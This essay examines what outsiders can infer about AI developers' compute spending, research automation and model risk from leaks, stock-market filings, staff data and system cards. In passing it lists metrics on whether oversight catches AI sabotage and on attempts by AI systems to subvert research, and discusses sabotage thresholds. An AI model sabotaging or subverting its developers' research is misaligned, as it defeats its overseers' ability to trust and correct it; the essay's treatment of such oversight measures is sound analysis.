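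Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research spending. Epoch therefore combined the two into a $5 billion total for research and development, estimated the cost of the final training runs separately, and counted the rest as research.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's training run by multiplying its estimates of the number of chips and the length of the run by a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of all three ranges give $130 million, the high ends give $1.2 billion, and the geometric midpoints give about $390 million. For other models released between spring 2024 and spring 2025, Epoch started from an estimate of training compute. Training GPT-4o with the estimated 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $14 million to $70 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. Epoch estimates that all the final training runs together cost about $500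 million.

That is 7% of the total. Serving users took 26%, and the remaining $4.5 billion, about two-thirds, went to experiments, generating training data, basic research, and any models OpenAI trained but didn't release. This last amount is found by subtracting the others from the total, so any error in those figures carries into it.

The conclusion that final runs were a small part of R&D holds even if the estimates are fairly far off. If OpenAI spread its research bill over four years, R&D spending rises to $7 billion and the final runs' share falls from 10% to 7%. If GPT-4.5 cost the full $1.2 billion, about three-quarters of R&D spending still went elsewhere.

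The inputs are less certain. The press reports relied on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections. Epoch checked the total against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its widely reported losses, which together imply spending well above $4 billion. This makes the $7 billion total plausible but doesn't confirm how it was divided. For 2025, Epoch estimates from reported figures that R&D and inference each took about half of OpenAI's compute.

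### Energy per query and the size of the fleet

Two of OpenAI's public statements, made for different purposes, allow a separate estimate of how much power ChatGPT uses. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. In July 2025 the company said users sent 2.5 billion prompts a day. Multiplying the two figures gives 850 megawatt-hours a day, or an average of about 35 megawatts.

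If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady rate during 2025, it was about 1.07 GW in the middle of the year. At Altman's figure for energy per prompt, ordinary ChatGPT prompts would then have used about 3% of it, so they could not have used the fleet's full capacity. Even if the true energy per prompt was five times higher, they would have used only about 17%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 97% went to training. Epoch's even split for 2025 implies that inference took around 530 MW of capacity, fifteen times the result from Altman's figure. To use that much power, each prompt would have to take about 5 watt-hours. Several things could explain the difference:

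- OpenAI also serves software developers who build on its models, and it generates images and video. A count of ChatGPT prompts leaves out the first group and may not reflect the energy used by the second.
- Altman didn't say how he calculated the average. It would rise as people made more use of reasoning models.
- The 35 MW is an average over the day, whereas the fleet's gigawatts measure the most power its equipment can draw. OpenAI needs enough chips for its busiest hours, and chips rarely draw full power all the time.
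- Altman's figure may count only the chips' electricity, or only the time they spend on a request.

### Disclosures, leaks and other companies' filings

OpenAI chose to publish its capacity in gigawatts, and Altman chose to publish the energy figure. A company's disclosure policy can control statements like these, but not the spending figures behind the 2024 split, which became public because journalists saw documents meant for investors. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors writes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 also leaked, and that the journalist Ed Zitron reported them and the *Financial Times* verified them. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft.

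Estimates of a company's capacity can also rely on figures from a rival. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, describes a memo in which OpenAI compared its capacity with Anthropic's. The memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch used that figure as the main basis for its estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had a motive to make its rival look small, so Epoch allowed for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The memo gave Anthropic about 75% of OpenAI's power, which fits poorly with another press report that Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could account for some of the difference.

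Suppliers also have to make disclosures. Nvidia disclosed in its annual report that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch concludes that this was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Friar's article, for example, calls it "a research and deployment company". Readers could therefore match the description to OpenAI's own publications even though Nvidia left out the name.

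Statements about future capacity are harder to use. OpenAI reported in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. Secured capacity includes data centres that don't yet exist, so the 10 GW figure can't extend the series of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 GW.

### What Anthropic's stock-market filing adds

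To sell shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI has filed one confidentially, but Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and an amended version a week later. It listed in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

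The filing puts Anthropic's total expenses for compute and infrastructure at $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* adds that expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier. Dividing $14.4 billion by 3.29 gives about $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, and so about $18.8 billion for the same months of 2026. Subtracting the first half of 2026 leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter, more than the previous two quarters combined.

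This jump doesn't mean that Anthropic's fleet doubled. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it spent $5.0 billion on compute rented under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. The other $4.8 billion is only slightly above the first half's average of $4.5 billion a quarter. Now that Anthropic is listed, it will normally have to publish results every quarter, so readers can repeat these subtractions.

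The filing also allows a rough split of Anthropic's compute bill, like the one for OpenAI. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of the bill. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost no more than $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's internal use of Claude. Unlike the OpenAI split, this one starts from figures that the company published and is legally responsible for. But Anthropic doesn't break down the 66%, so the cost of its final training runs is unknown.

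The S-1 also doesn't give gigawatts or the proportions of each type of chip. At $2 per H100-hour, $8.95 billion would rent an average of about 1.0 million H100-equivalents for six months, and at $1.50 it would rent 1.4 million. Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025 is between these figures, so the filing is consistent with it but doesn't narrow the range much.

The prospectus is more useful for checking outsiders' earlier estimates. Epoch had used a press figure of $6.8 billion for Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025, and the prospectus shows $7.3 billion for computing capacity. *Anthropic's S-1*, published in June by Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, tried to reconstruct the confidential filing from public records. It used reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the published accounts imply $4.73 billion.

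Readers could calculate the third quarter's revenue, which was missing from the October version. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that there were ways to derive it. One is to multiply the company's stated number of employees (about 5,300) by its stated revenue per employee over the past twelve months (more than $6.6 million), which gives about $35.0 billion. Subtracting the revenue from the last quarter of 2025 (about $2.1 billion) and the first half of 2026 ($16.3 billion) leaves $16.6 billion. A week later Anthropic published the actual figure of $16.96 billion, about 2% above the estimate.

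Outsiders were less accurate in estimating Anthropic's future commitments to buy and lease compute. The October filing described individual contracts but left the total blank. Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782–807 billion, about 10% below the $895.4 billion later reported in the amended filing. But its sum included two items that Anthropic's total leaves out because they have no fixed dollar amount. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists them as $125–150 billion for Google's chips and more than $20 billion for AMD's. Without them, the named deals come to $637 billion, 29% below Anthropic's total. The October filing had also mentioned other deals without describing them, so outsiders could not add their value.

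## What staff numbers reveal about research budgets and automation

Anthropic doesn't separate the compute it uses for training, research and internal work in its accounts, and most of its rivals publish no accounts. Outsiders could instead calculate a developer's spending on research compute from what it pays its researchers, if they also knew how it divides its research budget between people and compute.

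In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that developers record this division, along with 13 other measurements. The measurements are meant to track how far AI systems have taken over the work of developing AI, and whether people can still oversee that work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the current evidence in *When AI Builds AI* as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

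### Fourteen metrics and their sensitivity

Chan and colleagues rate how sensitive each metric would be to share:

| Metric | Sensitivity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | Low | Companies with strong results publish them anyway |
| 2. AI compared with people and mixed teams | Low to moderate | Results could undercut marketing or raise fears about jobs |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Low to moderate | Detailed results could reveal methods of attack |
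| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Low to moderate | Bad scores reflect poorly on products |
| 5. Gains in compute efficiency | Low to moderate | Lagging companies would reveal their position |
| 6. Staff surveys on productivity | Low | Answers are subjective and of little use to rivals |
| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | High | Reveals strategy and internal decision-making |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate | Detailed breakdowns could reveal priorities |
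| 9. Defects in AI-generated work | Moderate to high | Could reveal poor oversight |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Moderate to high | Could damage confidence and reveal vulnerabilities |
| 11. Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Reveals salaries and research objectives |
| 12. Distribution of compute | High | Reveals total resources and research productivity |
| 13. Capital share | Moderate | Reveals the structure of spending, but no techniques |
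| 14. What AI systems may do without approval | Moderate to high | Could reveal security practices |

The headcount rating also covers staff seniority and performance, which a company might measure by salaries or by progress towards team objectives. Chan and colleagues worry that publishing salaries would invite criticism and cause friction among staff, and that publishing objectives would reveal research plans. They consider the headcount itself less of a secret.

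Capital share is the percentage of AI research and development spending that goes to compute. Chan and colleagues rate it moderately sensitive because it doesn't directly expose a model's capabilities, specific techniques or detailed competitive information. They rate the distribution of compute highly sensitive because disclosing it would show rivals how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it.

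These ratings cover each metric separately, but the paper calls many of the metrics "most useful in combination". For example, it suggests reading capital share alongside the distribution of compute to tell whether a company is spending more on training or on running its models. Rivals could also combine the metrics, which the ratings don't account for.

The paper suggests that governments could collect capital share and compute distribution in confidence, possibly as industry aggregates, so companies would not have to publish everything they track. It also encourages independent researchers to estimate headcount from public sources. If they do, outsiders will already have a headcount estimate to combine with any capital share a company later publishes.

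### From payroll to compute spending

Let K be a company's research spending on compute, L its spending on researchers, and s its capital share, written as a fraction. If we ignore other costs, s = K ÷ (K + L). Rearranging gives:

K = L × s ÷ (1 − s)

A hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers who cost $1.5 million each has an L of $1.5 billion. If it publishes a capital share of 80%, its compute spending is $1.5 billion × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or $6 billion. If outsiders know only that the share is between 75% and 85%, their estimate of compute spending ranges from $4.5 billion to $8.5 billion.

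For small errors, the relative error in K is:

ΔK ÷ K ≈ Δs ÷ (s × (1 − s)) + ΔL ÷ L

The second term means that an estimate of payroll that is 20% too low makes the compute estimate 20% too low. The first term grows as the capital share approaches 100%:

| Capital share | Compute spending on a $1.5 billion payroll | Effect of a one-point error in the share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.5 billion | 4% |
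| 80% | $6.0 billion | 6% |
| 90% | $13.5 billion | 11% |
| 95% | $28.5 billion | 21% |

Rounding therefore protects a company more when compute dominates its budget. If the invented company rounds compute's share of its budget to the nearest five points and publishes 90%, the true share could be between 87.5% and 92.5%, which would put its compute spending between $10.5 billion and $18.5 billion.

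Chan and colleagues include other costs in total R&D spending, so the simple formula underestimates compute spending. If the invented company also spends $300 million a year on data and offices for its researchers, a capital share of 80% implies that it spends $7.2 billion on compute rather than $6 billion.

With a second year's figure, outsiders could estimate growth in compute spending more reliably than its level in either year. Suppose compute's share of combined spending on compute and payroll rises from 80% to 85% while payroll stays the same. Compute spending then rises by 42%. An outsider who underestimates pay by a third in both years will get both dollar amounts wrong but will still calculate 42%, because the error cancels out.

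Outsiders could estimate more if they also knew how a company distributes its compute. If the invented company said that its largest training run took 10% of its research spending on compute, the run would have cost $600 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, that buys about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. Outsiders could therefore estimate the company's training compute even though it had published only two percentages.

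### Where outsiders find headcount and pay

Chan and colleagues name LinkedIn as a source for headcount and hiring trends. But people write their own profiles, and some forget to update them after leaving. Job titles are a bigger problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their engineers and researchers "member of technical staff". That title doesn't separate researchers from people who build products on top of existing models, whom the paper excludes from its definition of a researcher.

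Author lists identify people who worked on a model or paper. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, credited contributors by team, including pre-training and evaluation. Such a list gives a rough minimum for the research staff, since it omits researchers whose projects the company hasn't published but can include people who helped only briefly.

Job adverts show whom a company wants to hire, which may differ from whom it hires. They are more useful for pay, because California requires employers with at least 15 staff to include a salary range. Visa filings give more exact figures. To hire a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa, an American employer must tell the Department of Labor the job title and wage, and the department publishes the data. However, the filings cover only part of the workforce, and some never lead to a hire.

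Neither adverts nor visa filings include the value of shares, which can be a large part of a researcher's pay. Suppose the invented company's researchers each get $400,000 in salary and $1.1 million in shares. An outsider using visa filings would estimate a payroll of $400 million and, at a capital share of 80%, compute spending of $1.6 billion instead of $6 billion.

Average pay can also change as a company automates junior work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%. If a senior hire costs twice as much as a junior one, that shift alone raises the average cost of a new hire by about 10%.

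Headcounts in stock-market filings are more reliable, but they usually cover more than research staff. Anthropic's total of about 5,300 employees includes lawyers and salespeople, so it is only an upper limit on the size of the research teams. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions a poll of 130 employees from those teams in March 2026, so they had at least 130 people. The upper limit is about 40 times the lower one.

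The filing also puts an upper limit on payroll. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, implying costs of $16.98 billion. Subtracting the $8.95 billion spent on compute leaves $8.03 billion for staff and everything else. Training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.93 billion of the compute spending. If the whole $8.03 billion had also been spent on research, Anthropic's capital share would have been at least 42%. Some of that money went to sales and other work, so the true share by these accounts must be higher.

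If Anthropic published its capital share, it would mainly reveal what it spends on researchers, because readers already have a good idea of what it spends on compute. A share of 80%, for example, would imply that staff and other research costs came to about $1.5 billion in those six months. The same metric would reveal compute spending at a company that keeps its accounts private.

Estimating the number of safety researchers is harder. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in a sample week in July 2026. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training a leading model. If each safety researcher used half as much compute as each of the other researchers, safety researchers would make up about 11% of the research staff. If each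 used a quarter as much, they would make up about 20%.

### Anthropic's figures on automation

Headcount is also evidence of automation, but hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect automation to eventually reduce the number of researchers a company needs, but they note that people may become more valuable until then, because AI makes each of them more productive. A rising capital share is ambiguous too, since larger training runs or more expensive chips would also raise it. The figures Anthropic published during 2026 on the work its model Claude does are more direct evidence.

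Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Together, these figures put a limit on how much code people still write. With eight times as much code per engineer, each engineer personally wrote up to 1.6 times as much as in 2024 if Claude's share was just over 80%, but only about 0.8 times as much if it was 90%. The figures therefore don't show whether engineers were writing more code themselves or less. They were writing less if Claude's share was above about 87.5%. The calculation is rough because it combines a typical engineer's output with a share of the whole company's code.

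Claude's share of the code also depends on what counts as code. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's leadership puts it above 90% if scripts and experimental code are included. The company's August 2026 Risk Report used the vaguer phrase "large majority", as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) records. This did little to hide the share, because anyone could still read June's figure.

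Research doesn't necessarily speed up as much as code output grows. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The median researcher in the March poll estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as without any AI. But the August Risk Report said the company's research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

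Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, according to Mint. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. By subtraction, more than 64% was at AL3 and less than 10% was below that level.

A single reading of 26% is hard to interpret, because it depends on how Anthropic divides its work into tasks and decides which ones Claude leads. The company calculated it from internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders can't see. But if it used the same method each time, the rise since February is informative even if the figures themselves are too high or too low.

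*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) notes that Anthropic charts the index back to August 2025, so readers can check whether it rises when a new model comes out. They could also look for increases that no release explains. Anthropic's chart of code per engineer marks when staff got access to the model Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release, so employees use some models before the public does. A sudden increase in a future index might therefore point to an unreleased model, but it might also come from better tools or a change in how Anthropic collects the data.

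### Inferring internal compute use

The index measures work, and a task that Claude leads may need very little compute or a great deal. Anthropic also reports compute figures for safety work, which used about 6% of the compute for all AI R&D and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven AI R&D in the sample week in July.

Anthropic published these percentages to show how much compute safety receives, but they also limit how much its automated research could have used. Safety work made up 6% of all R&D compute that week and 12% of the compute used for AI-driven work. If AI-driven work is a subset of the total, it therefore used at most half of the R&D compute, or about 57% if we allow for rounding. If it had used 60%, its safety part would have been 7.2% of the total, which is more than the 6% for all safety work.

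The limit would become an estimate if Anthropic also disclosed safety's share of the compute for work that AI did not drive. If that share were 4%, AI-driven work would have used a quarter of the total. Outsiders would still need to know what Anthropic counts as AI-driven, including whether it counts the experiments that agents start as well as the compute that runs the agents.

Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents, programs in which Claude carries out tasks over many steps, were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. To convert this into compute, outsiders would need to know how many of the agents were generating text at a given moment, how fast they did so, how large the model was and how efficiently the chips ran. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter in use. The following values are invented, except that the range for utilisation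 is the one Denain and Wu use for generating text in reinforcement learning:

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Agents generating text at once | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Tokens per second for each agent | 50 | 100 |
| Parameters in use | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Utilisation | 20% | 5% |
| H100s needed | about 600 | about 121,000 |

The result ranges from 0.05% to 10% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Neither end of this range includes the compute for reading long inputs or for experiments that the agents launch.

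The low case assumes only a fifth of the agents are active, because Business Today reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. That figure may not apply to all 30,000, since autonomous agents have less reason to wait.

Outsiders can use other published figures to estimate how many of the agents were autonomous. In August, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as the employees directing them. If all 5,300 employees had directed such agents for 40 hours a week, the agents would have worked about 1.27 million hours a week, equivalent to 7,600 agents running around the clock. The rest of the total Anthropic reported, more than 22,000 agents, would have been autonomous. But if the hours exclude waiting time, the same calculation gives about 38,000 open sessions, which is more than that total. Outsiders cannot rely on the estimate without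 knowing how Anthropic counts an agent's hours.

Anthropic also said it had analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August. If these came from the same 30,000 agents, each made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. Knowing the typical number of tokens per decision would then remove the need to guess speed and waiting time.

Future counts of agents would reveal less about compute use than they seem to. Twice as many agents would use twice as much compute only if they ran models of the same size and worked at the same rate, but Anthropic replaces its models every few months. However, if outsiders learned how much compute the agents used in one month, they could use that figure as a reference point for the rest of the series.

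METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has seen some of the missing data. Anthropic gave it access to information on compute, training and unreleased models, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that growth in compute did not explain the acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it called that percentage highly uncertain.

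Readers can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Anthropic may yet publish some of the missing information. Campbell reports that the company has proposed tracking the compute devoted to AI R&D. Even if it published this only as a percentage of its total compute, readers could estimate the dollar amount by multiplying that percentage by the compute costs in its quarterly accounts.

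## What a series of evaluation reports gives away

Anthropic publishes its safety tests in two series. It releases a system card with each major model. Since February 2026 it has also promised a Risk Report assessing the danger from all its models together, every three to six months.

### Six research tasks across three models

Anthropic used to treat a set of automated AI research tasks as rule-out tests. If a model failed them, it lacked abilities it would need to speed up AI research much, so Anthropic could rule that danger out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, compares three models on six of these tasks. The other two are Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The last column shows how many hours of human work Anthropic considers a given result to be worth:

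| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a small program for AI chips | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | above 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | above 12 = 4 hours |
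| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |
| A second internal set of tasks | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 | 0.6 (no hours given) |

Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on three of the six tasks and worse on the other three. Mythos Preview beat both on all six. Neither Opus model reached any of the three 40-hour marks under standard conditions, and Mythos Preview reached two. This supports Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend.

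The pace of progress looks different from task to task. The robot score rose by 1.5 points between the two Opus models and then by 9.9 points. The speed-up on language-model training doubled between the Opus models and then grew by only about half. A reader who followed only the training task would have concluded that progress was slowing.

Test conditions also affect the scores. Opus 4.6 reached 190× with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. With an experimental scaffold it reached 427×, more than Mythos Preview scored with the standard one. Anthropic also re-ran the Opus 4.6 tests after finding a bug that limited how much text some models could take in, so some scores in the April table may differ from those in February's card even though the model is the same.

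A series of reports can also show successive models approaching a threshold. On a long biology test that Anthropic had left unchanged, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Readers who saw the Opus 4.6 score in February could have guessed that the next model would exceed 0.80, although a rise of 0.02 is too small to indicate much about the danger.

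### Dropped tests and reworded thresholds

The documents from February to August 2026 also differ in what Anthropic tested and how it defined its thresholds:

| Item | What Anthropic did | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks scored from 0 to 1 | Dropped them in April | Recent models' scores are too close together to separate them |
| The six tasks above | Kept them for comparison but stopped using them to judge risk | The models have passed the level that the tasks can rule out |
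| Staff survey | Repeated it in April without follow-up conversations | The results are not comparable with February's |
| CoBench, a test based on Anthropic's past technical problems | Introduced it in the August Risk Report | Anthropic wanted a test that its best models still often fail |
| Threshold for sabotage by AI systems | Rewrote it so that several older models probably meet it | Meeting it isn't a sign of a sudden advance |
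| Threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Narrowed it in August | "Not crossed" means something different in April and August |

Anthropic said that it dropped the tasks scored from 0 to 1 because they "do not discriminate between recent model generations", and that it kept only tasks with no maximum score. But it also kept the compiler task, where a model can't pass more than 100% of the tests, so the stated rule doesn't fully explain the selection. Anthropic may have kept that task because its results still varied.

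Anthropic gradually changed how it used the remaining tasks. In the February card, it had already reported that Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations" (quoted in lifearchitect, 2026, *The Memo*). A test is saturated when models do so well that it can no longer distinguish between them or show how close they are to a threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with releasing the model but thought Anthropic's process for judging such models was breaking down.

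As the tests lost their value, Anthropic relied more on its employees' opinions. The judgement on Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. After the February survey, Anthropic discussed the answers with respondents, and the numbers fell. It skipped that step in April, so a higher number than in February could reflect either a better model or just the lack of follow-up discussions.

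In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey in the February Risk Report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, Anthropic's framing of the survey, and METR's own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The switch to opinions is still informative, because Anthropic would have had less need of them if its tests had shown Mythos Preview to be well short of the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

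The reworded thresholds are easier to misread. Anthropic sets them in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules. The version in force until February 2026 had a threshold called AI R&D-4. The new version has a similar one for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work. Anthropic reported in April that the new threshold applied to Mythos Preview, but noted that several past models would probably have met it too. A reader who compared only which models met the thresholds might mistake the change in wording for a leap in ability.

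In April, Anthropic's weapons threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make novel biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met it because they made such teams more productive in general. It judged that this reading missed the real danger and said it would probably revise the wording. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the August version depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes. He also argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think crossing it is harmless, because a company rushing to release a model will find reasons to make an exception.

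Anthropic did announce the change four months ahead, and the narrower wording may well describe the danger better. But a reader can't assume that "not crossed" meant the same thing in April and August.

Even small corrections can attract attention. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 shows that, soon after publication, the company narrowed a commitment from "all future models" to "all future frontier models" above a certain capability. Anthropic explained that it was restoring the wording of the Opus 4.5 card, and readers can check this by comparing the two cards.

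In June, Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk rating in the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. In August it raised its rating to "low". The summary's original "low" was more likely an ordinary mistake than an accidental disclosure of the company's real view, because Anthropic attributes the August rating to incidents in its cybersecurity tests that it found only later, in a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

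### The interval between internal use and release

The Mythos Preview card also records that Anthropic made an early version of the model available for internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. The company announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6, so for several weeks the company's most recent public assessment was out of date.

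METR evaluated an early version of the model in March and published its result in May. Fortune (2026) reported on the model on 26 March, after a leak that included a draft of Anthropic's announcement. By 7 April, some of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks. The general public did not get a comparable model until June, when Anthropic released Fable 5.

These dates affect estimates of the pace of progress. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 19 days before employees began using Mythos Preview and 61 days before the company announced it. Dividing the same gain by 19 days instead of 61 makes progress look about three times as fast. The 19-day figure is misleading because it compares one model's public release with another's first internal use. The date when employees first used Opus 4.6 would allow a fair comparison of internal progress.

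Readers can also combine the dates with the company's own rules. Anthropic must publish a discussion of an internal model's risks within 30 days of determining that they go significantly beyond those of its public models. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* uses this rule to infer when Anthropic made that determination. The discussion appeared on 7 April, so if Anthropic followed the rule, it had not made the determination by 8 March, about two weeks after employees began using the model. The post calls it unclear whether Anthropic broke this rule, because the policy sets no deadline for making the determination and doesn't define "significant". Its stronger complaint concerns a rule that requires a discussion when Anthropic publicly deploys a much more capable model. The post argues that giving partners access in March probably counted as public deployment.

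One interval isn't enough to estimate how far ahead Anthropic's internal models usually are. Mythos Preview was also unusual because Anthropic never made it generally available. If every future card gave the date of first internal use, readers could calculate a typical interval and see whether it was growing.

### What outsiders can infer about Model 2

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic described an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it trains many exploratory versions of models without intending to release them. Employees were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The Risk Report described the situation as of 15 July and came out on 14 August, so Model 2 existed at least 30 days before the public heard of it.

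Anthropic called Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but said the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Two of the scores thezvi reports give different impressions of its size. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. He equates that with about a month of progress. On CoBench, which asks a model to find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic has already solved, the results were:

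| Model | CoBench score | Points short of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 30.2 |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 34.7 |
| Model 2 | 62.8% | 22.2 |

Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully substitute for its research staff. Model 2 scored well below that, but it closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and 85%.

The comparison with Mythos Preview is less reliable. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which lowers that model's score more than any other model's. Some of Model 2's eight-point lead over Mythos Preview may come from this selection, but the selection can't explain Model 2's larger lead over Mythos 5.

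The two measures may differ because Model 2 is specialised. Thezvi guesses that Anthropic didn't give it a full range of general skills, so the index understates how useful it is inside the company. A model trained for Anthropic's own work would do better on Anthropic's own past problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Model 2 had not gone through the company's full set of pre-deployment tests, which may be another reason for caution. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

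A rival can still infer that the best model Anthropic sells may not be the best it has. Model 2's use in generating data suggests that it may help train later models, so some of its abilities could reach customers even if Anthropic never releases it. Rivals could also try to estimate its training compute from its scores, though that method is uncertain. If Anthropic publishes CoBench scores for future models, the release date of the first one to reach 62.8% will show roughly how long the public waited for Model 2's level of performance.

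Readers should be careful with wording that only hints at hidden models. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic claims the strongest cyber capabilities "of any model we have released". The words "we have released" leave room for a stronger unreleased model, but a company might write them out of habit.

### What silence should mean in theory

Economists have studied what readers should infer from omissions, such as tests missing from a card. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argue that readers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. Their argument holds only if disclosure is free, sellers can't lie, and readers know the seller has the information.

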